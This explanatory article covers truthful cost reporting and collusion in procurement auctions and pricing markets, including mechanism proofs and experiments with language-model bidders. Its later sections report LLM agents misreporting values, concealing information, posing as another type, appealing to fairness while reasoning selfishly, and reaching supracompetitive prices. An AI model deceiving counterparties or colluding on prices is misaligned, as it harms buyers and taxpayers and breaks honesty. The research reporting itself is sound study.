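# Collusion and truthful cost reporting by AI agents in procurement and pricing markets

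## What is a procurement or pricing market, and what does honest bidding mean in it?

In procurement, a firm or public body describes a job, invites suppliers to make offers and gives the contract to the supplier whose offer it likes best. If the offers differ only in price, this is a reverse auction, in which sellers bid and the lowest bid wins. In a pricing market, sellers post prices, customers buy or go elsewhere, and each seller revises its price after seeing what it sold and, often, what its rivals charged. Petrol stations and shops on online marketplaces work this way.

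Procurement and pricing markets differ mainly in what a seller can see and how soon it can react. A supplier submits a sealed bid once and learns the other bids afterwards, if at all, whereas rivals can see a posted price and respond the next day. But tenders repeat too. The OECD's (2025) guidelines on bid rigging in public procurement list frequent, similar purchases among the conditions that help suppliers collude, because a group that divides up contracts can punish a member who cheats by competing for that member's share of them.

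Airlines, hotels and shops have used pricing algorithms for decades, according to *AI and collusion* (2026), an overview by the CMA, Britain's competition authority. Agents built on large language models are newer. These programs take a goal in ordinary language, plan, and then act, for instance by submitting a bid or changing a price.

### Whom the agent works for and what its instructions contain

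An agent acts for a principal, the firm that gains or loses from the deal. In procurement, the principal may be the buyer or a supplier. Pactum (2026), which sells procurement software, announced in March 2026 that buyers can let its agents negotiate autonomously with many suppliers at once, though this is the company's description of its own product.

On the pricing side, Anthropic's *Commerce agent* guide describes a merchant agent that recommends price changes within limits set by the shop. A person must approve each change, outside the conversation with the agent, before it takes effect. Anthropic released the code on 1 September 2026, according to noze's *Anthropic releases commerce-agents*. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; revised August 2026) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as recent adopters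 of generative AI pricing tools. These cases show that companies use such tools, but not how much the tools decide.

The agent receives its instructions in a text prompt. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a laboratory study of language models as bidders, uses a prompt that contains the bidder's identity, its opponents, the auction rules, the bidder's private value for the item, and the answer format. The auctions in that study sell the item to the highest bidder; in procurement, the supplier's cost takes the place of the private value. In *ProcureGym* (2026), a simulation of China's national drug purchasing, the prompt gives the agent the role of pricing strategist for a company bidding to supply a particular tablet, and describes the company, for example, as medium-cost with a leading position.

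A pricing agent also needs a history. The prompt that Fish and colleagues wrote first tells the agent to maximise the user's long-run profit. It then gives the cost of a unit, discourages prices above a ceiling, and lists up to 100 past rounds, with every seller's price and the agent's own sales and profit. The model has no memory between calls, so the agent also writes down its plans and insights, which the program pastes into the next prompt. Each run lasts 300 rounds. The instructions do not suggest cooperating with the rival, and the agent does not learn whether the rival is a machine.

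Other designs call the model less often, since each call costs money. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also test agents that read a summary of past rounds and, every 25 rounds, output probabilities over a list of possible prices. Ordinary code then draws each round's price using those probabilities. In both designs, the prompt states the goal in words and the program has no profit formula to maximise, which leaves the model some room to interpret what its principal wants.

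The principal often did not build the agent. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), a study of bidding by small models, points out that a company running a vendor's bidding agent can read the agent's reasoning but cannot replace it. Rival firms may buy from the same vendor, or from vendors that build on the same model. If their agents run on the same model, the agents are copies, even if each firm has written its own instructions.

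### Five suppliers and one job

Suppose a buyer wants one job done and five suppliers could do it. A supplier's private cost is what the job would cost it, which only the supplier (or its agent) knows. The private costs are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The buyer's reserve price, the most it will pay, is 110.

In a second-price procurement auction, the lowest bidder wins and the buyer pays it the second-lowest bid. Each supplier does best to bid its cost, roughly because its bid determines whether it wins but not how much it is paid. If the two lowest costs are 60 and 70 and every supplier bids its cost, the supplier with cost 60 wins, receives 70 and makes a profit of 10.

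In a first-price procurement auction the lowest bid wins, and the buyer pays exactly that bid. A supplier that bids its cost now earns nothing even when it wins, so it adds a margin. How large a margin depends on what it expects of its rivals. Say that each supplier regards every rival's cost as equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 110, independently of the others. There is then an equilibrium (a pattern of bidding from which no supplier gains by departing alone) in which a supplier with cost *c* bids

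*b*(*c*) = *c* + (110 − *c*)/5.

The divisor is the number of bidders, so the margin shrinks as more suppliers take part. For the supplier with cost 60, the formula gives a bid of 70. It expects to win if all four rivals have costs above 60, which has probability (50/60)⁴, or about 48 per cent, so its expected profit is 4.8. A bid of 74 would earn 14 if it won, but it would win only 32 per cent of the time, for an expected profit of 4.4. A bid of 66 would earn 6 and win 71 per cent of the time, for an expected profit of 4.2. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* tests agents on the same kind of trade-off in an auction where the bidder is buying. The agent sees a menu of bids, each with an estimated chance of winning, and must pick the most profitable one.

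| Private cost | Bid in the second-price auction | Bid in the first-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 70 |
| 70 | 70 | 78 |
| 80 | 80 | 86 |
| 90 | 90 | 94 |
| 100 | 100 | 102 |

The buyer pays 70 under both rules, but the exact match is a coincidence. If the second supplier's cost were 62, the buyer would pay 62 in the second-price auction and still 70 in the first-price one. Over many auctions with costs drawn as above, the buyer pays the same on average under both rules.

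Under both rules, the job also goes to the supplier with the lowest cost. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) uses this allocation as its benchmark for the lowest social cost, meaning the resources the work consumes, regardless of what the buyer pays.

### When a bid above cost is honest

Every first-price bid in the table is above cost, but none is dishonest. A first-price bid is an offer to do the job at that price, and the supplier with cost 60 who bids 70 will do the job for 70. The usual definition of truthful bidding in auction theory can mislead here. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (2026) defines a truthful bid as one equal to the supplier's production cost, which makes sense in a mechanism designed to elicit costs. When the buyer pays what the winner bids, however, a rational supplier bids above cost to secure a profit, as *Eliciting Truthful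 Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) notes.

Truthful reporting means stating one's true private cost when a buyer or a mechanism requires it. A bid in a second-price auction is in effect such a report. If the supplier with cost 60 bids 75, the supplier with cost 70 wins and receives 75. Compared with truthful bidding, the buyer pays 5 more, the job uses 10 more in resources, and the supplier that misreported loses a profit of 10.

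A direct question about cost is a separate case because an agent can profit from a false answer. Suppose the contract lets the buyer order the same job again at cost plus 10 per cent, and the buyer asks the winning agent for its cost. The true answer, 60, gives a price of 66. If the agent answers 75, the price is 82.5. Answering 75 is a misreport whichever auction rule decided the original contract, and the agent's earlier bid of 70 does not excuse it.

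Some statements fall in between. An agent negotiating for the supplier with cost 60 may write that its principal cannot go below 80. Read literally, that is a false claim about cost, though many human negotiators would call it bargaining. An agent can also give a wrong figure without trying to deceive, by misreading its instructions or making an arithmetic error, and the buyer still overpays.

The OECD describes genuine competition as companies setting their terms "honestly and independently". An honest participant both sets its bids independently of its rivals and reports its true cost where the rules require it. A supplier can fail just one of these requirements, for example by lying to the buyer about its cost without having contact with any rival. Members of a cartel may tell one another their true costs and use that information to rig the auction.

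Copies of an AI agent complicate the requirement that bids be independent, because two copies working for rival firms may answer the same tender in similar ways without communicating. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of infrastructure for trade between agents, distinguishes this from dishonesty. Honest agents in the survey follow the prescribed protocol, but they can still make dependent errors if they share a model, a prompt or a data source.

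### What rivals can pool, and who pays for it

Collusion is conduct through which rivals jointly get better prices than they would by competing independently. This economic definition is broader than the legal one. For that reason, Bichler and colleagues avoid the word and refer only to prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for high prices that learning algorithms reach without any human designing them to.

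Rivals who coordinate their bids in an auction form a bidding ring. The ring chooses a winner in advance, and the other members either stay out or submit cover bids, which are set too high to win but make the auction look competitive to the buyer. The OECD also lists bid rotation, in which members take turns winning, and market allocation, in which they divide up customers or regions.

Suppliers can also pool cost information while still bidding separately. A supplier that knows the next-lowest cost knows how high it can safely bid. Rivals can share this information through a common software tool rather than directly. The law firm TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* reports that on 2 March 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information, including pricing data, through a tool run by the data company CoStar. The investigation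 concerns suspected sharing of room prices, but such a tool would work equally well for sharing suppliers' costs.

Sellers in a pricing market can collude by holding prices at a common high level or by agreeing not to undercut each other. In a 2016 case, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

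The poster sellers colluded explicitly, by agreement. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high by watching and responding to one another's prices, without an agreement or messages. If each seller expects its rival to match a price cut, neither gains much by cutting, and both may keep their prices high. This happens most easily where prices are public and change often. In sealed tenders, it requires repeated rounds and results that bidders can see afterwards. The distinction matters legally because parallel conduct of this kind is not in itself unlawful, as the law firm Linklaters notes.

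A high price alone does not prove collusion of either sort. The benchmark is the competitive price, which independent, self-interested sellers would reach in a single encounter, and any price above it is supracompetitive. Bichler and colleagues put the competitive price at the cost of a unit when sellers offer identical goods at the same cost. When the goods differ and some customers prefer one seller's version, the competitive price is above cost even without coordination. An observer therefore needs an estimate of costs and demand before calling a price supracompetitive, just as a buyer cannot condemn a first-price bid merely because it includes a margin.

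If all five suppliers in the example form a ring, the one with cost 60 can bid 110 while the others stay out, and the buyer pays 110 instead of 70. The extra 40 moves from the buyer to the ring, and the job still costs 60 to do. Taking turns to win can also waste resources, because the same job costs 30 more to do when the supplier with cost 90 wins.

The reserve price limits the damage only to the extent that the buyer sets it well. If the buyer sets it by asking suppliers what such jobs cost, and their agents overstate those costs, the reserve will be too high and a ring can charge more. Customers in a pricing market have no reserve price to announce, so their protection is to buy less or go without.

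Rigged bids can also lower quality or reduce choice, and in public procurement taxpayers bear the loss. An older OECD page says public procurement is about 12 per cent of GDP in OECD member countries and estimates that eliminating bid rigging could help reduce procurement prices by 20 per cent or more. Pachnou (2026) repeats the 20 per cent figure in slides on the OECD's guidelines. The figure is a rough estimate of what human cartels cost and does not measure collusion by AI agents.

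## Which payment rules make it best for a supplier to report its true cost?

A buyer usually cannot check what suppliers say a job would cost them. But it can choose how the bids determine the payment, and under some payment rules a supplier gains nothing by misreporting its cost. To identify these rules, we consider one supplier that acts alone and cares only about its profit on this job.

The economist William Vickrey proposed the second-price rule for sealed-bid contracts in his 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. He worked out most of his results for sales, where the highest bid wins, but they also apply to procurement because a cost is a negative value. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare applies this to a paving contract, where a firm that would spend $2.7 million on the work and wins with a bid of $3 million makes $300,000.

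### Truth in a second-price auction

For the supplier with cost 80 among the five whose costs are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, let *m* be the lowest rival bid or the reserve price of 110, whichever is lower. The supplier wins and receives *m* if it bids below *m*, and gets nothing if it bids above *m*. Its bid therefore affects whether it wins, but not how much it receives if it does.

Suppose the supplier's true cost is 80 but it bids 95. If *m* is below 80, it loses with either bid, and if *m* is above 95, it wins with either bid and receives the same *m*. The bids lead to different results only when *m* is between 80 and 95, where bidding 80 would win the job and earn a profit of *m* − 80, but bidding 95 loses it. Overstating its cost therefore never helps the supplier and sometimes makes it lose a profitable contract.

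If the supplier instead understates its cost and bids 65, the result changes only when *m* lies between 65 and 80. The supplier then wins a contract that it would have lost with a true bid, but it loses money because it is paid *m* for work that costs it 80.

| Lowest rival bid *m* | Profit from bidding 80 (true) | Profit from bidding 95 | Profit from bidding 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
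| 72 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| 88 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 105 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The argument works for any cost, any false bid and any *m*, whether the rivals bid their costs, add large margins or misread the tender. Game theorists call truthful bidding weakly dominant because no other bid ever does better, and every other bid does worse against some rival bids.

The word "weakly" matters in practice because, in half the rows of the table, both false bids earn exactly what the true one does. An agent that learned only from its own results could therefore misreport for a long time before it noticed any loss. Experiments are needed to find out whether language-model agents do bid their costs.

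The rule also spares a bidder from working out who else will bid or how. It only has to work out its own cost, and Vickrey expected that the reduced effort might attract more bidders. However, the rule requires suppliers to trust the buyer. A buyer that has received bids of 60 and 70 could invent a bid of 61 and pay 61 instead of 70. To prevent this, Vickrey proposed that all bidders deliver their bids to a trustworthy third party, who would certify them before the buyer sees any.

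Paying the winner even more, such as the third-lowest bid, can make it profitable for a supplier to report less than its true cost. The supplier with cost 70 could bid 55, beat the supplier with cost 60 and collect 80, for a profit of 10, whereas it would have earned nothing by bidding its cost. Vickrey made the same point for sales, where a third-price rule leads bidders to bid above their values.

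### The first-price rule

To find the equilibrium margin in a first-price auction, suppose there are *n* suppliers whose costs are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the five-supplier example, 0 stands for a cost of 50 and 1 for a cost of 110.

Suppose that every supplier bids according to some formula *b*(*c*) that rises with cost. A supplier with cost *c* could depart from the formula by bidding as if its cost were *z*. It would then win if all *n* − 1 rivals had costs above *z*, so its expected profit would be

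(*b*(*z*) − *c*)(1 − *z*)ⁿ⁻¹.

In equilibrium, this must be largest at *z* = *c*. Setting the derivative with respect to *z* to zero at that point gives

*b*′(*c*)(1 − *c*) = (*n* − 1)(*b*(*c*) − *c*).

The left side measures the gain from a slightly higher price, and the right side the loss from a slightly smaller chance of winning. Try a margin that is a fixed fraction *k* of the distance from *c* to 1, so that *b*(*c*) = *c* + *k*(1 − *c*). The slope of this formula is 1 − *k*, and the condition becomes 1 − *k* = (*n* − 1)*k*. Hence *k* = 1/*n*, and the equilibrium bid is

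*b*(*c*) = *c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*.

To check that this is a maximum, substitute the formula into the expected profit. The derivative is then (*n* − 1)(1 − *z*)ⁿ⁻²(*c* − *z*), which is positive when *z* is below *c* and negative when it is above, so the profit is highest at *z* = *c*. A bid outside the formula's range does no better, because a bid of 1/*n* already wins for certain, so bidding less only lowers the price, and a bid above 1 never wins. Lecture notes from Brown University prove the selling version in a similar way, by assuming that all other bidders follow the formula and checking whether the remaining one should.

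| Private cost | Bid with 2 suppliers | Bid with 10 suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

With one rival, a supplier adds half the distance to the highest possible cost. With nine rivals, it adds a tenth.

The buyer's average price follows from a fact about random draws: *n* points scattered evenly between 0 and 1 divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length. The lowest cost is therefore 1/(*n* + 1) on average, and the second-lowest is 2/(*n* + 1). In a second-price auction with truthful bids, the buyer pays the second-lowest cost, so the expected price is 2/(*n* + 1). In a first-price auction, the supplier with the lowest cost wins and receives its bid, which averages

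1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × 1/(*n* + 1) = 2/(*n* + 1).

On a cost scale from 0 to 1, the buyer's average payment is 0.67 with two suppliers and 0.18 with ten. With five it is one third, which is 70 on the scale from 50 to 110. The buyer in the example paid exactly 70 under both rules because each of the five costs equals the average for its rank.

The average price is the same under the first-price and second-price rules, but the price varies more under the second-price rule. Vickrey calculated that its variance is larger by a factor of 2*n*/(*n* − 1) with *n* bidders, which is 4 with two bidders and about 2.2 with ten. A buyer with a fixed budget might prefer the first-price auction for that reason.

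The first-price equilibrium also depends on what suppliers believe about one another. Suppose ten suppliers take part, but the one with cost 0.2 thinks it has only one rival. It bids 0.60 instead of 0.28, and its chance of winning falls from about 13 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. Such mistakes can send the job to a supplier with a higher cost. Known differences between suppliers can also send the job to the wrong one. Vickrey showed that when bidders draw from different ranges, the first-price rule may not pick the best bidder, and the average price may be higher or lower than under the second-price rule.

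In a first-price auction, a supplier that bids above its cost cannot lose money, whatever the others bid. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* therefore calls the format "ex-post safe".

### Several lots

Buyers often split a purchase into lots, and some suppliers can do two lots together for less than the two would cost separately. If the buyer pays each winner its bid, it has to choose among combinations of bids that include margins of different sizes. *Exploring Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism for Electricity Markets* (2016) points out that a grid operator buying power reserves under this rule minimises inflated bids rather than true costs. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) raises the same objection for auctions where suppliers can offer any quantity.

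The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price rule to such cases. Suppliers report their costs for each lot or bundle, and the buyer picks the combination with the lowest reported total. Each winner then receives

the cheapest total without that winner − the reported costs of the other winners.

With a single lot, there are no other winners, and the cheapest total without the winner is the second-lowest bid. The formula therefore pays the winner that bid, just as the second-price rule does.

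Take a buyer that wants a northern and a southern stretch of road repaired, and three suppliers with the following costs.

| Supplier | North | South | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | does not offer | does not offer |
| Q | does not offer | 50 | does not offer |
| R | 85 | 70 | 125 |

If all three report truthfully, the buyer chooses P and Q at a total cost of 110. Without P, the cheapest option would be R for both stretches at 125, since R for the north and Q for the south would cost 135. P therefore receives 125 minus Q's cost of 50, which is 75. Without Q, the cheapest option would again be R for both at 125, since P for the north and R for the south would cost 130. Q therefore receives 125 minus P's cost of 60, which is 65. Each makes a profit of 15, the amount by which its presence lowers the total cost, from 125 to 110.

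P cannot gain by misreporting its cost. Any report below 75 gets it the same job and payment. If it reports more than 75, the total for P and Q exceeds 125, so the buyer hires R instead. If P's true cost were 80, reporting 60 would win it the northern stretch, but it would be paid 75 and lose 5.

In general, a supplier's profit is its payment minus its true cost, which equals the cheapest total without it, minus the sum of its own true cost and the other winners' reported costs. The supplier cannot influence the cheapest total without it, so it wants the sum to be as small as possible. If it reports truthfully, the buyer minimises that same sum when choosing the winners. A false report cannot lead the buyer to a combination with a smaller sum. The proof requires the buyer to find the cheapest combination, not just a good one, which can be hard when there are many lots and bundles. *VCG Auction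 Mechanism Cost Expectations and Variances* (2013) states that a supplier's payment depends only on other suppliers' costs and is never less than the supplier's own cost.

VCG can be expensive for the buyer. In the road example it pays 140, although R would have done all the work for 125. *Frugality ratios and improved truthful mechanisms for vertex cover* describes a standard measure of such overpayment, the worst-case ratio between the total payment and the cost of the cheapest alternative that uses none of the winners. The ratio in this example is 140/125, or 1.12, but the paper notes that VCG payments can far exceed the true cost of the work. Vickrey doubted that a public agency could ever justify the cost of his scheme for goods sold in variable quantities. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2004) set out to explain why the auction for several items is rarely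 used in practice despite its popularity among academics. The auction is also vulnerable to manipulation by groups of bidders.

### The cheapest auction for the buyer

The second-price auction and VCG give the work to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, but a buyer may care more about how much it pays. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, showed how a seller can maximize its expected revenue. The procurement version reverses the roles, so the buyer minimizes its expected payment.

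His first step, the revelation principle, shows that the buyer loses nothing by considering only auctions in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium. For any equilibrium of any auction, the buyer could instead ask each supplier for its cost, compute the bid that the supplier would have made, and apply the original rules to those bids. No supplier gains by lying, because the bid computed from its true cost is already its best response to the other suppliers' bids. In the uniform example, the buyer could collect reports and pay the lowest-cost supplier *c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium there but not a dominant strategy, because it is best only if the rivals are truthful too.

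The next step is to work out what a truthful report costs the buyer. Start with a single supplier and a take-it-or-leave-it price *p*. Let *F*(*p*) be the probability that the supplier's cost is at most *p*, and *f*(*p*) the corresponding density. If the buyer raises *p* slightly, it gains a deal with a supplier whose cost is just above the old price. But it also pays the increase to every cheaper type of supplier, which would have accepted anyway. Per unit of added probability, the extra expense is

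*c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*),

evaluated at *c* = *p*. This is the virtual cost, and Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2025), in *GenAI vs. Human Creators*, use it to design payments for a platform that buys content. The second term reflects the profit that the buyer must leave to cheaper suppliers so that they do not pretend to be expensive. As Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, note, a buyer that wants to minimise its payments selects the supplier with the lowest virtual cost.

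For costs spread evenly between 50 and 110, *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) is *c* − 50, so the virtual cost is 2*c* − 50. It rises with *c*, so the supplier with the lowest cost also has the lowest virtual cost. If the job is worth 110 to the buyer, the buyer should buy only if 2*c* − 50 is at most 110, which means *c* is at most 80. The best auction is therefore an ordinary second-price auction with a reserve price of 80 instead of 110.

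The lower reserve sometimes leaves the buyer without a contract even though a supplier could have done the job for less than it is worth to the buyer. How much the buyer gains in return depends on the number of suppliers.

| Suppliers | Buyer's average gain, reserve 110 | Buyer's average gain, reserve 80 | Chance of no contract at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 50% |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 25% |
| 5 | 40 | 40.3 | 3% |

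With one supplier, the reserve is the buyer's only source of bargaining power. With five competing suppliers it adds almost nothing.

The buyer's best auction can also be wasteful when suppliers differ. Suppose one supplier's costs range from 50 to 110 and another's from 70 to 110. If their actual costs are 80 and 85, their virtual costs are 2 × 80 − 50 = 110 and 2 × 85 − 70 = 100. The buyer gives the job to the second supplier because its virtual cost is lower, even though the work then uses 5 more in resources. Handicapping the stronger supplier discourages it from exaggerating its cost when that cost is low.

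The payment has the same form in all these cases. Ai and colleagues write it as the reported cost plus the integral of the supplier's chance of keeping the work over every higher cost it might have reported. For a single job, the supplier keeps the work if its reported cost is below some threshold, so the payment equals that threshold. In the five-supplier auction, the winner reported 60 and could have reported anything up to 70 and still won, so the buyer pays it an extra 10 to make truthful reporting its best choice. With costs on the scale from 0 to 1, a buyer that knew all costs would pay 1/(*n* + 1) on average, half of what it pays in either standard auction.

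A buyer cannot avoid this expense by switching between first-price and second-price auctions, because the expected price is the same in both. Myerson proved that the average payment depends only on who gets the job in each case and on what the highest-cost supplier expects to earn, and both are the same in the two auctions.

The buyer needs an estimate of *F* to set the reserve. If the estimate is poor, the buyer pays too much or fails to buy too often, but Myerson's payments still make it best for a supplier to report its true cost. When virtual cost does not always rise with cost, the buyer has to smooth it before ranking suppliers, which means treating some different costs as equal.

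### What the proofs assume

Each proof holds the other suppliers' reports fixed while one supplier changes its own. Vickrey states that his result requires the absence of collusion, and Ai and colleagues make the same assumption for their main mechanism. If the supplier with cost 70 agreed to bid 110, the winner would receive 80 instead of 70, and the dominance proof does not rule out that agreement.

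The supplier must also know its own cost. Myerson distinguishes uncertainty about a bidder's own preferences from uncertainty about the quality of the object, which other bidders may know something about. A paving firm that is unsure how hard the ground is has the second problem. It might revise its estimate if it learned that its rivals expect much higher costs, so it has no fixed figure to report. An agent that has only a rough budget from its principal is in a similar position.

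Suppliers with private information about quality as well as cost can misreport both. Hu and colleagues study sellers of data who know their cost per sample and how informative their samples are. If the buyer knows the quality, a version of the second-price rule makes truthful cost reports weakly dominant. Otherwise, sellers can gain by exaggerating quality, so Hu and colleagues add a statistical test of the delivered data. With the test, a seller does best by reporting almost truthfully, adding a small markup to its cost that shrinks as the purchase grows.

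A third assumption is that each bidder appears under one name. Suppose the only competing offer in the road example is R's 125 for both stretches, and a new firm can do both for 100. The firm receives 125 if it bids under its own name. If it instead registers two companies that bid on one stretch each and report a cost of 50, each company receives 125 − 50 = 75, and the firm collects 150 for the same work. Rules that remove this incentive are called Sybil-proof, and *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* shows that a rule can reward truthful cost reports without being Sybil-proof. The problem is most serious where the buyer cannot verify who the bidders are.

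Finally, nobody may later use the reported figure in a way that affects the supplier. Vickrey saw this difficulty in markets where an agency keeps adjusting its price in response to what traders report. Suppose the buyer in the five-supplier example repeats the job next year and sets the new reserve at this year's lowest bid plus 10 per cent. If the winner truthfully reports 60 this year, next year's reserve will be 66 and the winner will receive 66 for the repeat job. If it reports 69, it still wins this year and receives 70, but next year's reserve will be 75.9 and it will receive 70 again. The false report earns it 4 more, provided that no rival bids between 60 and 69 this year. Rivals can use the figure too. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* observes that participants in repeated auctions with public bids may learn one another's costs, and a supplier that expects this has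 a reason to hide its own.

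## Do language-model agents report their true costs?

The dominance proof shows which bid pays best in a second-price auction, but not whether a language model will make it. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested this on two of Meta's open models. In each trial, three bidders running on the same model competed for one item. Their prompts gave them private values, for example 40, 65 and 90. The auction used the VCG rule, which for a single item is the second-price rule, so the bidder with value 90 should bid 90, win and pay 65.

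| Model | Highest-value bidder won | Winner bid exactly its value | Winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75 to 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | always 90 |

Llama 3.1's winning bids averaged only 0.9 below the true value, with a standard deviation of 5.4, which looks more like imprecision than a strategy. The errors also cost the bidder nothing, because any bid above 65 wins the item for 65. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that someone who checked only whether the right bidder won would see no difference between the models.

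The same errors would matter if the values were closer together. A bid of 75 would lose the item to a rival who bid 85, and a bid of 100 would beat a rival who bid 95 but at a loss of 5. Errors in losing bids also matter in procurement, because the lowest losing bid sets the price. If the supplier with cost 70 in the five-supplier example reported 76, the buyer would pay 76 instead of 70. The 1-in-30 and 30-in-30 counts cover only winning bids.

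Thirty trials are enough to tell these two models apart, but too few to show that Llama 4 Scout always bids truthfully. A model that misreported in one auction out of twenty would produce 30 truthful bids in a row about 21 per cent of the time. The winner's value was also 90 in every trial, so the count mostly measures how consistently a model answers one question. Both models are small, come from the same family, and bid only against copies of themselves. In the first run with Llama 4 Scout, the program read the first number in each reply as the bid instead of the last, which made the model appear less truthful than it was. Albayaydh and Zhao fixed the error and reran the test.

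### How the mistakes compare with those of people

Human bidders often misreport in second-price auctions as well. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, whose current version dates from September 2026, compared five models with people in seven auction settings. They told each model only to maximise its expected profit. For each setting they calculated

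100 × average distance between the bid and the theoretical bid ÷ average theoretical bid.

A score of 10 means that bids differ from the theoretical bid by 10 per cent of the average theoretical bid. In a second-price auction, the theoretical bid is the bidder's true value.

| Auction | Human score |
|---|---|
| First-price, item worth the same unknown amount to all | 47.6 |
| First-price, independent private values | 24.8 |
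| Second-price, item worth the same unknown amount to all | 18.2 |
| Second-price sealed bid, related values | 9.3 |
| Rising clock, rivals' exits hidden | 5.8 |
| Second-price, independent private values | 5.6 |
| Rising clock, rivals' exits visible | 3.5 |

Published experiments rarely report individual bids, so Shah and colleagues reconstructed these scores from summary statistics. They therefore rely on the ranking of the formats rather than the exact scores.

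GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash broadly match people in which auction formats produce larger bidding errors. All three deviate more from theory in first-price than in second-price auctions, and they make smaller errors in clock auctions wherever there are enough data to compare. Over five formats, the rank correlation between GPT-4o and people is 0.60, which, without ties, means that they order eight of the ten pairs of formats the same way. Llama 3 8B makes errors several times larger than people do, and its order is reversed. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bids almost exactly as theory predicts in the private-value settings where it gave usable bids, but it gave no usable bids in the clock auctions.

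The direction of the errors matters more to a buyer than their order. People in second-price auctions tend to bid above their value. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama mostly bid below it, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku errs by overbidding, as people do. A supplier makes the equivalent of a low bid by asking for more than its cost. If the pattern carried over to procurement, three of the five models would overstate their costs and raise the price, whereas the typical human error would lower it. This is a guess about how the models would behave as suppliers, because all these auctions were sales.

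The results for clocks suggest that a buyer could try a procurement clock, starting at the reserve price of 110 and lowering the price step by step until one supplier is left. At each step, the supplier with cost 60 only has to decide whether it would still do the job at that price. Even describing a sealed second-price auction as a clock made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid more truthfully. It did not help Gemini, which was already close to truthful in that format.

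### Bargaining, where concealment can pay

Negotiations have no payment rule that rewards telling the truth. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer bargained for up to ten rounds over a quantity and a total payment, sending messages with their offers. Both knew that each unit cost the seller 30, but only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high (80 units on average) or low (40).

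The experiment is indirect evidence about cost reporting, because the private information is demand rather than cost, but the incentive to misreport is similar. A buyer with high demand can gain by pretending its demand is low, because a seller who knows that demand is high can ask for more. A supplier with low costs can likewise gain by pretending its costs are high.

In the study's 2,160 main negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then labelled what each buyer message disclosed. The table shows the average share of a buyer's turns in each category.

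| What the buyer's message does | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| States the truth directly | 27.2% | 21.3% |
| Implies the truth | 21.0% | 30.8% |
| Withholds the information | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Poses as the other type | 4.0% | 1.4% |

Buyers rarely lie outright about their demand, but they often say nothing about it. The game does not require them to disclose it, so silence is not a misreport. The prompt tells the buyer to maximise its payoff and calls its knowledge of demand a "private advantage". Even so, buyers with high demand reveal it, directly or by implication, in nearly half of their turns.

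Each agent is also prompted to write down its reasoning, which the other side doesn't see. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 13.8 per cent of high-demand buyers' turns as attempts to pass for low demand when given both this reasoning and the messages, compared with 4.0 per cent when given the messages alone. Buyers may do some of this pretending through their offers, for instance by ordering fewer units than they want. But the two labelling schemes differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

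Liang and Xu also looked for agents that appeal to fairness in public while reasoning selfishly in private. Google's models did this more often as sellers than as buyers, by 9.3 percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen models did it more often as buyers, by 8.7 points. The gaps for OpenAI's models were small or not significant. These figures compare the two roles and do not measure how common the behaviour is overall. The agent writes its private reasoning on request, so that text may not reflect how the model chose its offer.

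Buyers running on more capable models pretended more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 11.1 per cent of turns as pretending when buyers ran on the flagship models, 6.9 per cent for the middle tier and 4.5 per cent for the weakest. In the sealed-bid auctions, by contrast, GPT-5-mini was the most accurate bidder. Both results would make sense if stronger models follow their incentives more closely, telling the truth when the rule rewards it and concealing it when that benefits them. But this explanation does not fit the finding that high-demand buyers pretended least when they were impatient and the seller was patient (9.2 per cent of turns, against 17.8 per cent when both sides were patient), since in theory that is when they have the strongest reason to pretend.

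The newest models in these experiments, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, so the results do not cover the frontier models of 2026. If the pattern just described continues, a newer model could be more truthful in an auction but less candid in a negotiation.

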